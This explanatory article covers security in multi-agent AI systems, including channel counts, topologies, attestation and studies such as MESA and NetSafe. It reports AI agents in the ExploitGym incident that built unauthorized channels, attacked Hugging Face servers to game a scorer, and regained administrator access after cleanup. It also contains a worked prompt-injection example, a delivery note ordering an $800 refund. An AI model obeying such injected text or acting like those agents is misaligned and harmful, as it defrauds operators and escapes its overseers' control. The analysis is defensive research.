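# Communication between AI agents as an attack surface, and whether attestation can limit its growth

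## Agents, messages and the ways in for an attacker

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue a task by calling tools and exchanging messages. Tools are functions that the agent's software runs at the model's request, such as a database query or a payment. A language model on its own only produces text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a holiday, for which a language model can write a travel plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. An attacker who deceives an agent can therefore make it send money, not just write a bad paragraph.

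A multi-agent system consists of two or more separately addressable agents whose outputs can affect one another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines them by interaction rather than by the number of models. Five agents running on the same model can therefore form a multi-agent system, but a single agent that drafts, criticises and revises an answer is not one. Agents can affect one another through messages, shared memory, votes and delegation, in which one party gives another the right to act for it, usually within limits.

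A channel is a directed route by which one agent's output reaches another, so two agents that can each write to the other have two channels. The pattern of channels is the system's topology. A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can try to influence it. Channels are part of the attack surface because what an agent accepts from another agent can change what it does next. The number of possible channels grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. One proposed remedy is attestation, which is signed evidence of what software or configuration is running that another party can check. Its advocates hope that attested channels would keep the danger from growing as fast as the number of channels.

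### Why developers divide work among agents

Kong and colleagues describe how developers increasingly build each agent for a single domain. A task that crosses domains then needs several agents, sometimes belonging to different companies. For example, a traveller's agent has to deal with the hotel's and the railway's agents because neither company will share its internal systems.

Dividing work among agents may also improve security. A single assistant that reads customers' messages and holds the payment credentials exposes the payment tool to whatever a customer types. Splitting the work lets a developer give those credentials to an agent that never reads a customer's words directly. But Kong and colleagues argue that collaboration across organisations significantly enlarges the attack surface. Yang and colleagues argue that the same architecture may raise or lower risk, depending on the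 models, the protocols, the roles and the property that needs protection. The risk depends heavily on how far the agent with the credentials relies on the other agents' messages.

### One refund request, message by message

As an example, an online shop might run a refund service with five agents. The customer-facing agent talks to customers. The database agent can read order records. The policy agent applies the shop's refund rules. Only the transaction agent can pay out money. The supervisor breaks each request into steps, sends each step to the right agent and decides when to go ahead.

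A customer types that the headphones in order 4417 arrived broken and that she wants her money back. Eight messages between agents follow.

| No. | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer-facing | Supervisor | Refund request for order 4417; customer reports broken headphones |
| 2 | Supervisor | Database | Request for the record of order 4417 |
| 3 | Database | Supervisor | $80 paid by card, delivered nine days ago, no earlier refund, plus the delivery note the customer wrote at checkout |
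| 4 | Supervisor | Policy | Question whether the rules allow an $80 refund for goods reported broken after nine days |
| 5 | Policy | Supervisor | Approval: the rules allow refunds for damaged goods within 30 days, up to the price paid |
| 6 | Supervisor | Transaction | Instruction to refund $80 to the card used for order 4417 |
| 7 | Transaction | Supervisor | Confirmation of payment, with a reference number |
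| 8 | Supervisor | Customer-facing | Outcome to pass on to the customer |

Each message uses its own channel, and every channel begins or ends at the supervisor, so the topology is a star. If the database agent could also write directly to the policy agent or the transaction agent, the service would have more than these eight channels.

The transaction agent pays the refund after message 6 without having received the complaint, the order record or the refund rule. It pays because the supervisor instructs it to. Nobody has established that the headphones were broken. They are still "reported broken" in message 4, but message 6 contains only an amount and a card. Yang and colleagues identify this loss of information as a general hazard. Each exchange can be valid on its own while the whole run becomes unsafe, because a summary or a delegation has dropped the origin, purpose or authority that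 a later decision needed. In this example, the loss happens without an attacker.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent follows as an instruction, even though its author had no right to instruct the agent. In the refund service, an attacker can easily put such text in the delivery note, where most customers write something like "leave with the neighbour". Suppose this customer writes instead that the shop has already approved an $800 refund on the order and that the supervisor should skip the policy check. The database agent correctly copies the note into message 3, because the note is part of the record. If the supervisor follows the note, it leaves out messages 4 and 5 and instructs the transaction agent to pay $800. The attacker has stolen no password and altered no software, and every message came from the agent named as its sender.

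Ordinary software has a good defence against the equivalent trick. A programmer can send a database a query with gaps in it and supply the customer's text separately, and the database then treats that text as a value even if it looks like a command. Language models in common use do not separate instructions from data in this way. The agent's software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and the results of tool calls into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model computes each next token from the whole sequence. Markers show where each piece begins and who supplied it, and developers train models to give more weight to instructions under some markers than under others. Further training can strengthen this learned tendency, but nothing in the model's construction guarantees that it will hold for wording that is new to the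 model.

A stricter separation would also interfere with the agent's job. The supervisor is supposed to act on what is in the order record, so a delivery date of nine days ago should favor a refund and a date of two years ago should not. A note that a refund "has already been approved" is worded as a fact, and it might be a good reason to pay if a member of staff had written it in a different field. It is an attack because of who wrote it and what that person had the right to decide, and the supervisor cannot reliably determine either from the sentence itself.

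Communication between agents makes the problem harder, because many of the messages are legitimate instructions. A transaction agent that ignored every instruction in an incoming message would never pay a refund. Yang and colleagues note that injected text, once in the system, may stay within one agent, pass to others, persist in shared state, influence a joint decision or gain authority through delegation. The delivery note is an example of the last, because the customer cannot order a payment but the supervisor can.

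An agent is compromised if it serves an attacker's aim, whether because someone altered its software or because its input misled it. A check on the software may reveal an alteration, since the altered version differs from the approved one. The same check won't reveal that an agent was misled, because the agent is still running the software its developer approved.

An injection that succeeds in a multi-agent system may not depend on the channels between agents. A single agent with access to both the order records and the payment tool might have obeyed the same delivery note, in which case the five-agent design did not create the weakness. Yang and colleagues therefore ask for a comparison in which the experimenter removes the interaction between agents and checks whether the harm persists, shrinks or disappears. Without that comparison, an attack on a multi-agent system provides little evidence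 about the danger of having many agents.

### What the two main protocols standardise

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises how an agent reaches tools and data. A host, the application that contains the language model, uses a connector called a client to communicate with servers, and each server can offer data, prompt templates or tools for the model to use. In the refund service, the database agent could read orders through one MCP server and the transaction agent could issue payments through another. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026, and the maintainers plan the next for 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that each request is now self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities,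 whereas earlier versions relied on a continuing session. In the announcement's sample request, that identity is only a name and version number, which don't prove who is calling. The revision also tightens the separate authorization procedure, for instance by tying a client's credentials to the server that issued them. The specification requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and advises treating descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers acknowledge that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles, so whoever builds the application has to enforce them.

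The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 was finalised on 12 March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer's guide from the foundation that now hosts both protocols. A2A defines four main objects. An Agent Card is a file in which an agent's operator publishes its name, skills, network address and the credentials a caller must present; version 1.0 also provides for signed cards. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, a Message carries text, files or structured data, and an Artifact is what the task produces. If the shop rented its policy agent from another company, the supervisor would read that agent's card, send message 4 and follow the resulting task until it reached a final state such as completed, failed or rejected. The protocol would not show the supervisor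 the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, so the supervisor could not see what produced message 5. A2A's designers chose this opacity deliberately, because it lets companies cooperate without disclosing their internal systems.

The delivery note could reach the database agent as an MCP tool result and leave it as part of an A2A message, with both protocols working correctly. In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, each message has the role "user" or "agent", and in Ghumare's sample code, messages from the delegating side have the role "user". Chatbots conventionally use the same label for the person whose requests the model should carry out. How much weight the receiving model gives the message depends on how the receiving agent's developer passes it to the model.

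### Where an attacker can stand

Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions for an attacker, and the refund service has room for all of them.

An **outsider** controls content or services beyond the system's boundary. If the database agent collects delivery updates from a courier's website, someone who can edit that website can get the agent to read their text without contacting the shop.

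A **user** acts through an interface that the shop provides. The customer with the false delivery note is a user, and so is a customer who types a false claim into the chat.

A **member** is an attacker who controls one or more of the participating agents. A member who has taken over the policy agent can approve every refund in message 5 and use any other channels that agent has.

An **infrastructure** attacker controls components that the agents share, such as the router that carries their messages, a common store or the monitoring service. An attacker who controls the router could change $80 to $800 in message 6 in transit. Yang and colleagues also place the coordinator in this group, so an attacker who controls the supervisor counts as an infrastructure attacker even though the supervisor is an agent.

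An attacker's position only partly determines how much harm it can do. A member attacker who controls the database agent can falsify records but has to deceive the supervisor before any money moves, whereas one who controls the transaction agent can make payments directly. Positions can also change during a run, so a list of attackers drawn up at the start can become outdated. Once the outsider's text on the courier's website has misled the database agent, the outsider has some of a member's influence, and the messages that follow carry the database agent's genuine credentials. Yang and colleagues add that many studies hold the set of agents and their permissions fixed, whereas deployed systems may create new agents, reroute messages and grant authority while they run.

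### Authentication, authorization and attestation

Security practitioners have begun to treat messages between agents as a separate problem. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks. Its top ten for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025) has a separate entry, ASI07, for "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". The example given is spoofed messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents. The announcement names incidents for memory poisoning and rogue agents but none for ASI07, so the entry is better evidence that practitioners consider the risk distinct than of how often it has caused harm.

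ASI07 is also narrower than its title suggests. According to the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, it covers unauthenticated or unprotected messages, while malicious content that alters an agent's objectives falls under ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack". The false delivery note reached the supervisor over a channel between agents, but it would belong mainly to ASI01 because the database agent really did send message 3.

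Three kinds of check are relevant to such messages. Authentication establishes who sent a message, for example whether message 6 came from the supervisor. Authorization establishes whether that sender may have the requested action done, for example whether the supervisor may order a refund of this size. The A2A Protocol specification separates these two in its error rules. A server must reject a caller whose credentials are missing or invalid, and must return a different error to a caller who has proved its identity but lacks permission. Attestation provides evidence of what is running at the other end. A verifier checks this evidence against approved values to determine whether the supervisor is running the software and configuration that the shop expects.

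In the refund service, a signature covering all of message 6 would expose the router's change from $80 to $800. An authorization rule would stop the policy agent from ordering a payment itself. Attestation could reveal that someone had replaced the supervisor's software, or its standing instructions if the evidence covers them. The supervisor that obeyed the delivery note can pass all three checks, because it is genuine, has permission to order refunds and runs approved software. The $800 payment would fail under a tighter authorization rule that made the transaction agent look up the price of order 4417 itself and refuse to refund more than that. This rule would not stop a customer from getting $80 back by falsely reporting that her $80 headphones arrived broken.

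## How many channels there are

The refund service, a star of five agents, has eight channels. If all five agents could write to one another, there would be 20. The gap widens quickly as a system grows.

### Counting the channels in a mesh

In a mesh of n agents, each agent can send to the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) channels. Each pair of agents has two channels, one in each direction, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five agents have 20 channels, 50 agents have 2,450, and 100 agents have 9,900.

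The number of channels grows at the same rate as the number of pairs, but the two counts can differ because each channel runs in one direction. A developer might let the database agent write to the transaction agent but block messages the other way. That pair then has one channel, and only the database agent can use it to mislead the other.

The number of channels, n(n − 1), equals n² − n. For large n the second term hardly matters, so the number of channels grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Doubling a mesh from 50 to 100 agents multiplies its channels by slightly more than four. Each new agent adds two channels for every agent already present, so the sixth agent adds 10 and the 101st adds 200.

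Most systems are still small. *WebWeaver* (2026), a study of attacks that infer which agents talk to which, puts the typical size in research and in practical deployments at 2 to 10 agents. If ten agents can all write to one another, they have 90 channels, which a careful person could review one at a time. But Microsoft Research has red-teamed (deliberately attacked to find weaknesses) a live internal platform with over 100 agents. If all its agents could write to one another, the platform would have more than 10,000 channels.

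### Topologies that grow more slowly

Many tasks don't need a mesh. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists sequential, hierarchical, debate and group structures as the common ones. A sequential structure is a chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next. A chain of n agents has n − 1 channels if work only moves forward and 2(n − 1) if agents can also reply. A star also has 2(n − 1) channels, because each of the n − 1 outer agents has a two-way link to the centre. So does a hierarchy with two-way links in which each agent except the top one has a single superior. A debate in which every agent reads every other agent's argument needs a mesh.

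| Topology, with two-way links | Channels | 5 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2(n − 1) | 8 | 98 | 198 |
| Star | 2(n − 1) | 8 | 98 | 198 |
| Ring | 2n | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| At most 4 partners each | up to 4n | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| Mesh | n(n − 1) | 20 | 2,450 | 9,900 |

The fourth row follows a general rule. If each of n agents has at most d partners, there are at most nd channels and nd/2 pairs, and the total grows in proportion to n as long as d stays fixed. It is easy to overlook that d grows with n when the limit is a percentage. If a company lets each agent contact about a tenth of the others, 100 agents have roughly 10 partners each and 1,000 channels in total, while 1,000 agents have roughly 100 partners each and 100,000 channels in total. The number of channels grows a hundredfold when the number of agents grows tenfold, just as in a mesh.

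Developers can also combine topologies. If 100 agents work in twenty teams of five, with a mesh inside each team and another among the team leaders, the teams contribute 400 channels and the leaders 380. The total is 780 channels, less than a tenth of the number in a full mesh.

The number of channels in a system doesn't measure the danger they pose. A chain and a star of the same size have the same number of channels, but an attacker who controls the centre of the star can write directly to every other agent, which no agent in a long chain can do. A count also gives a channel that carries payment orders the same weight as one that carries confirmations. *MESA* (2026) sets out to prioritise the channels that are critical to security.

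### Shared stores

Agents can also interact without sending messages, "by modifying shared environments" (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). These environments include a shared memory, a folder of files and a message board.

Suppose the shop gives its five agents a case file for each refund, and all five can read and change it. The developer has set up five connections, but whatever one agent writes in the file can reach the other four. Each pairing of a writer with a reader counts as a channel, so the file creates 5 × 4 = 20 channels. In general, n connections to a store create up to n(n − 1) channels, the same number as in a mesh. The developer's diagram still shows a star with one extra box, but the delivery note that the database agent copies into the file can now reach the transaction agent without passing through the supervisor.

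Restricting write access to a shared store reduces the number of relations. If all n agents can read the store but only w of them can write to it, there are w(n − 1) relations. With 100 agents, that is 9,900 relations if all of them can write, 990 if ten can, and 99 if only one can. If only the supervisor can edit a noticeboard, the number of relations grows no faster than in a star network.

Text in a store can also matter for longer than a direct message. The sender of a message chooses who receives it, but any agent that later has read access to a store can read what was left there, possibly long after the writer has stopped running. Yang and colleagues treat this "state propagation" separately from message transfer because it can bring an influence back after the original exchange has ended. If the shop's agents consulted old case files as precedents, a customer's false note could affect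 a refund handled months later by an agent that did not exist when the customer wrote it. The n in the formula must therefore include every agent that uses the store during its lifetime, not only those running at the same time.

### Possible, declared and used channels

The number of channels in a system depends on whether one counts possible, declared or used channels. Possible channels are all the routes that the agents' software, permissions and shared services allow, intended or not. Declared channels are those the developer lists in the configuration. Used channels are those that carried data from one agent to another in a particular run.

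The refund service has eight declared channels. If its five agents share a network and any of them can contact any other, it has 20 possible channels. An ordinary approved refund uses all eight declared channels. When the policy agent refuses a refund, the supervisor never contacts the transaction agent, so the run uses six. The successful attack through the delivery note also uses six, because the supervisor skips the policy check. An operator could therefore distinguish the proper refusal from the theft by checking which channels went unused, but not by only counting the used ones.

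Declared channels are the easiest to count. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building multi-agent systems, represents a workflow as a directed graph whose nodes are agents or tools and whose edges carry messages, so a developer can count the channels by reading the program. Safeguards can be placed along the same edges. *From Shield to Target* (2026) tests a LangGraph system with NeMo Guardrails, software that intercepts and validates each message before it reaches the next agent. Channels that run through shared stores are harder to count from the graph. If ten agents use one memory tool, the graph shows an edge between each agent and the tool, but not the up to 90 ordered pairs of agents that these edges connect. *From Shield to Target* tests shared memory as a separate entry point, alongside agent messages, tool outputs and user instructions.

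An operator needs logs to count used channels, and logs cover only the routes that somebody thought to record. Possible channels are harder to count because the operator has to list every place that one agent can write to and another can read from, including services built for other purposes. There are at most n(n − 1) ordered pairs among n agents, but there can be more routes than pairs because the same two agents may be able to reach each other by message, through a file and through a public website. A defender has to consider each route.

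Keeping the declared graph secret offers limited protection. *WebWeaver* tested its inference attack on networks of 5 to 20 agents and found that the accuracy of the reconstructed graph did not fall as the networks grew. An attacker may therefore learn which agents exchange messages without seeing the configuration.

### Agents that start other agents

The formulas treat n as fixed, but some agents can start others while they work. OpenAI, for example, trains its most advanced models to use a collaboration tool that lets an agent launch a small number of subagents, delegate parts of its task to them and exchange information with them.

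The number of channels that new agents add depends on which agents they can contact. Suppose that each of the five agents in a mesh starts two helpers. If the helpers join the mesh, it grows to 15 agents and the number of channels rises from 20 to 210. If each helper can exchange messages only with the agent that started it, the ten helpers add two channels each, for a total of 40. A developer who reviewed only the original 20 channels has therefore reviewed less than a tenth of the total if the helpers join the mesh, and half if they don't.

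A changing population also undermines safety claims that depend on the proportion of compromised agents. A group that decides by majority vote may be safe while fewer than half of its members are compromised. If one of five agents is compromised and starts five helpers that follow its aim and are allowed to vote, the compromised share rises from 20 percent to 60 percent. Yang and colleagues point out that such claims depend on the rules for who may join, who may start new agents and whether new agents inherit the trust placed in the agent that started them.

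When an agent in a mesh of n agents stops during a run, its 2(n − 1) channels disappear, but anything it wrote to a shared store stays until someone deletes it.

### Channels that carry no text

Operators can read the messages that agents send through recorded channels. In some experimental systems, agents instead pass each other internal model states, such as the KV cache, which holds the intermediate values a language model stores for text it has already processed. An agent can continue from another agent's cache without either of them writing any text. This saves the time needed to generate text and avoids losing information when converting the state to text.

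Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, examined whether an attack could travel this way. Their main system was a chain of four agents (a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judger) with three cache handoffs. They first attacked the system with ordinary malicious text and recorded how its internal states differed from those in a clean run. They then derived a vector from that difference and added it to the internal states in new runs that contained no malicious text.

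The unaltered system correctly answered 87 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers altered the handoff from the critic to the refiner, accuracy fell to 2.7 percent with the most effective of their three methods for deriving the vector, and did not fall with the least effective. The 2.7 percent figure is a best case for the attacker, because the researchers searched for the settings that did the most damage while the output still looked valid. The attacker needed access to the infrastructure that runs the models, and the harm was wrong answers, not misuse of tools.

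Passing caches doesn't change the number of channels, since the chain still has three handoffs, but it makes inspecting them less useful. A monitor that reads text would find nothing to object to in any of the three, because the altered content never appears there as text.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents created an undeclared channel. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent had its own isolated computing environment, and OpenAI intended none of them to communicate with each other, so there were no declared channels between them. However, they could all install software packages from the same internal store.

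OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August, describe what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note in the package store asking for ideas. Other agents answered it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR estimates that by the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on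 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

No outsider directed the attack. METR and OpenAI both trace the behaviour to tasks that could not be solved as intended, which left many of the agents looking for another way to get a passing score. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions to the tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

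Among 1,200 agents there are 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 possible pairs. One shared store connected all of them through 1,200 connections, one per agent. The number of possible pairs may be higher, because 719,400 includes only the agents that took part. Tens of thousands were running, and even 20,000 with access to the same store would make almost 200 million pairs.

The agents used only a small part of this network for direct messages. METR classified 24,778 messages as addressed to a particular agent. The 719,400 pairs of agents have 1,438,800 channels, so even if each of these messages took a different channel, they used less than 2 percent of the total. But a note on an open board can also influence agents it wasn't addressed to, so a log of senders and addressees is not enough to count the channels that mattered. On the morning of 11 July, one agent discovered a way to extract data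 from Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack.

Communication was also unevenly distributed among the agents. METR estimates that a single coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with this coordinator, directly or through others. The board had no built-in addressed channels, but when its list of entries became too long to read conveniently, some agents created personal mailboxes where others could leave messages. METR counted 19,504 messages that used these mailboxes.

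Any agent could post on the board under any name, so nothing there proved who had written an entry. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published a key, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. METR also found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

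These numbers are estimates. METR had AI agents do most of the sorting and reading because the transcripts were too long for people, and it expects that some of the errors these agents made went unnoticed. The agents that used the board also had other undeclared channels, leaving messages elsewhere in the package store and exchanging files through outside services. METR believes these carried a small minority of the traffic.

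OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the routes as "unauthorized channels". OpenAI's technical report contrasts them with the official collaboration tool, which lets agents exchange information. OpenAI believes that training with that tool taught its models that cooperation is beneficial, and that some of them then learned to look for other routes when the tool was switched off. If this is right, leaving channels out of a configuration does not remove an agent's tendency to look for them.

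In principle, a single store is much easier to close than 719,400 separate links, but OpenAI had already closed this one once and agents had started using it again. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the package store since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's security responders linked suspicious activity to an improvised message board but did not think they needed to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store and erased its contents. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, responders disabled 311 repositories within the store that agents had used for messages.

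## Whether more channels mean more exposure

An attacker gains nothing from a channel it can't influence, and little from one whose messages don't affect the outcome. A count of channels doesn't measure either property. *MESA* separates a channel's exposure, which is whether a particular attacker can get harmful content into it, from its criticality, which is what happens if harmful content passes through it.

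### Weighting the channels

Five messages from the refund service show how far the two properties can diverge.

| Message | What an attacker needs to falsify it | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer's request | Access to the chat | The supervisor starts checking a false claim |
| 3. Order record | An order with a delivery note | The supervisor may take the note as fact |
| 5. Policy approval | Write access to the shop's rules | The supervisor orders a payment the rules forbid |
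| 6. Payment order | Control of the supervisor or the router | Money leaves the shop |
| 7. Payment confirmation | Control of the transaction agent or the router | The shop's records are wrong, but the money has already moved or stayed |

Message 6 is the most critical, but few attackers can reach it. Message 1 is open to everyone, but the supervisor expects customers to be wrong sometimes. Message 3 is dangerous because attackers can reach it easily and its contents are easy to believe.

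A weighted measure of the attack surface combines the two properties. For each channel, let x be the probability that the attacker can put harmful content into it, and let k be the probability that the system then produces the wrong outcome. If the attacker tries every channel once, the expected number of successes is the sum of x × k over all channels. In a mesh of n agents, this equals n(n − 1) times the average of x × k. The total grows with the square of the number of agents only if that average stays the same. If the average falls in proportion to 1/n, the total grows only about as fast as n. A plain count of channels assumes that x and k both equal 1 for every channel.

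### Corrupting one channel at a time

*MESA* measures k directly. The experiments first ran each task without interference, then repeated it while intercepting a single channel and replacing its messages with relevant but false information from a language model. Every other agent ran normally and could ignore, repeat or correct what it received. An attack succeeded if the system got wrong a task it had previously got right. In one example, a rewritten message from the database agent turned a correct refusal of a refund into an approval.

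The researchers tested eight topologies with five to seven agents each: a star, a chain, a ring, a hierarchy, a hybrid, a mesh and two random networks. They used five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) with up to 27 billion parameters. There were three tasks. The customer-service task had 20 invented cases about refunds, exchanges and warranties, and used the same five roles as the refund service. The software task had 50 programming problems. In the debate task, identical agents discussed 75 questions in mathematics and common sense.

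In customer service, corrupting one channel succeeded on average about 35 percent of the time in the chain and about 10 percent in the mesh. The chain has only four channels because work moves in one direction, and an agent near the end has no other source for what earlier agents knew. An agent in the mesh hears from four others and can notice when one of them disagrees. How a task divides information also mattered. In the debate task, where every agent sees the whole question, attacks succeeded only 7 percent of the time on average, even in the weakest topology.

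Multiplying these rates by the number of channels gives the expected number of successes if an attacker corrupts each channel once, in separate runs:

- Chain: 4 channels × 35 percent = 1.4
- Mesh: 20 channels × 10 percent = 2.0

The mesh had five times as many channels as the chain and about 1.4 times as many successful attacks. Which topology is more dangerous depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. With one attempt on a random channel, the attacker is 3.5 times as likely to succeed against the chain as against the mesh. An attacker that can try every channel has an 82 percent chance of succeeding at least once against the chain and an 88 percent chance against the mesh, assuming each attempt independently has the average chance of success.

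The ratio of 1.4 is a rough estimate based on rounded averages over several models. In a later test with two of them, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen-3.5-9B, attacks on the mesh almost never succeeded, so for those two the mesh's total may well be lower than the chain's. The comparison also covers only five agents, wired in two ways. It shows that the average criticality of a channel can fall when a developer adds channels, but not how quickly it would fall as a mesh grew from five agents to 50.

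The calculation also assumes that the attacker can reach every channel. *MESA* tests this assumption by sorting channels according to the access an attacker would need. Channels from the internal agents, such as the supervisor, were often the most damaging, with a success rate of about 70 percent in the ring. Channels from the customer-facing and database agents, which an outsider can influence far more easily, had success rates of 5 to 18 percent. False content did more damage from the database agent than from the customer-facing agent, because the other agents treated database reports as facts but were more suspicious of customers' statements. The same difference in trust makes the false delivery note more effective.

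When the attacker could use only one randomly chosen reachable channel, the baseline success rate was 5 percent in the chain, 4 percent in the mesh and 16.3 percent in the star. The chain's large disadvantage almost disappeared. Exposure can therefore change both the size of the danger and which topology looks worst.

### Finding the critical channels in advance

Some channels within each system were also more critical than others. In customer service, the most vulnerable 20 percent of channels accounted for 59 percent of successful attacks. A defender who could identify those channels beforehand could concentrate on protecting them.

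MESA, the ranking method that gives the paper its name, tries to do this without any data from attacks. It combines eight measurements of each channel. Six come from the graph of agents and channels, including how many of the shortest routes between agents use the channel, whether messages could take another route, and how many connections the sender and receiver have. The other two come from ordinary trial runs. In one, the researchers remove the channel and record how much the system's accuracy drops. In the other, they replace the channel's messages with uninformative filler. MESA ranks the system's channels on each measurement, reverses the rankings for measurements that indicate redundancy, and averages all eight rankings equally.

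Most of the useful information comes from the trial runs. A defender who watched the top 10 percent of channels in MESA's ranking would cover 33.9 percent of successful attacks in customer service, compared with 16.9 percent for a ranking based on the graph alone, 15.5 percent for a random choice, and 39.6 percent for a ranking based on the attack results themselves. (The random choice does better than 10 percent because a defender of a four-channel system can't watch less than one channel.) Even a detailed analysis of the graph was therefore hardly better than chance at this level of monitoring, and a count of channels uses far less information than the graph does.

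Watching a channel only helps if the defender can recognise a harmful message. The researchers added a detector that checks whether a message's claims are supported by the receiver's other evidence and withholds the message if they aren't. They tested it on two models and five topologies:

| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented (95% interval) | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent, chosen by MESA | 32.2 percent (21 to 44) | 93.3 percent |
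| 20 percent, chosen at random | 14.0 percent (0 to 29) | 97.4 percent |
| All | 34.0 percent (16 to 54) | 90.9 percent |

MESA's selection prevented nearly as many attacks as monitoring everything, although the intervals are wide and overlap. Even with a detector on every channel (last row), about two-thirds of the attacks succeeded, and the detector wrongly flagged about 14 percent of harmless messages. Better placement reduces the number of channels that need monitoring, but it doesn't help the detector recognise the attacks it misses.

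A fixed ranking also helps an attacker who knows it. In another test, the defender protected the top two channels and the attacker corrupted the next three. The attacks succeeded up to 97 percent of the time in the sparse topologies, compared with about 7 percent in the mesh. Choosing the two protected channels at random from the top four reduced the average attack success rate in the chain, ring and star from 58.3 to 47.8 percent.

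MESA works best where agents hold different information. In the software task, where all agents see the specification, its selection of channels beat a random one by only 1.2 percentage points. Its score correlated weakly with attack success in the two random networks, which offer many alternative routes. MESA also ranks channels only against others in the same system, so adding up the scores would not measure a system's total attack surface or show how that total changes as the system grows.

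Most of these results involve a single corrupted channel. When the attacker corrupted two, three or five random channels, the average success rates across all eight topologies were 35, 39 and 50 percent, respectively. The second and third channels added less than the first, but the single-channel figures still understate the danger from an attacker who controls several.

### Why NetSafe reached a different conclusion

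*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that highly connected systems are more vulnerable. It first appeared in October 2024, and most of its experiments use GPT-4o-mini, so its accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. Its design still matters because later work often cites the paper as evidence that dense networks are dangerous or that topology affects safety.

Yu and colleagues gave six agents the same question. One agent was an attacker, told to defend a wrong answer and rebut anyone who disagreed. Each agent first answered alone, then repeatedly read its neighbours' answers and reasons and revised its own. The table gives the accuracy of the five honest agents on the tenth turn, for 153 factual statements and 113 mathematics problems. The channel counts and the attacker's positions follow from the connectivity and centrality values the study reports.

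| Topology | Channels | Attacker's position | Share of channels leaving the attacker | Facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10 | End | 10% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| Mesh | 30 | Any | 17% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Ring | 12 | Any | 17% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Binary tree | 10 | Root | 20% | 75.0% | 83.0% |
| "Star" | 20 | Centre | 25% | 66.8% | 84.8% |

The "star" also has links between neighbouring outer agents, so it has 20 channels rather than 10. It did worst on the factual statements, where accuracy had started at 95 percent, and this result is the main support for the claim about connectivity. But the mesh, which has the most channels, came second on facts and first on mathematics. Yu and colleagues also compared the topologies' ranking by a standard measure of connectivity with their ranking by final accuracy. The correlation was −0.20 for facts, −0.40 for common-sense questions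 and 0.80 for mathematics, where a positive value means better-connected systems did better. The average was close to zero.

The attacker's position fits the factual results better. The attacker could write to one agent from the end of the chain, but to all five from the centre of the star. Accuracy on facts falls steadily as the attacker's share of the channels rises. Five topologies are too few to establish a rule, and the pattern does not hold for mathematics, where all the results are within three points of one another. But the table gives no good reason to blame the number of channels. *BlindGuard* (2025), a study of how to detect malicious agents, likewise attributes the high risk of a star to the central agent's ability to broadcast.

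The attacker's share of the channels also helps to reconcile the two studies. Corrupting one channel in *MESA* affects a quarter of the channels in the chain and a twentieth in the mesh. Taking over one agent in *NetSafe* affects a tenth of the channels in the chain and a sixth in the mesh. Comparing the chain and the mesh on customer service and factual statements, the weaker topology in each study was the one where the attacker had the larger share.

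The attacks in *MESA* and *NetSafe* also differ in persistence. In most of *MESA*'s tests, only one channel carries false information, and the agent at its sending end stays honest with all the others. The attacker in *NetSafe* repeats and defends its answer on every turn. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) offers a simple model of agents arguing over repeated turns, prompted partly by the disagreement over whether stars or meshes are more vulnerable. In this model, each agent's next belief is a weighted average of its fixed starting belief, its current belief and its neighbours' current beliefs. An agent's stubbornness is the weight it gives to its starting belief.

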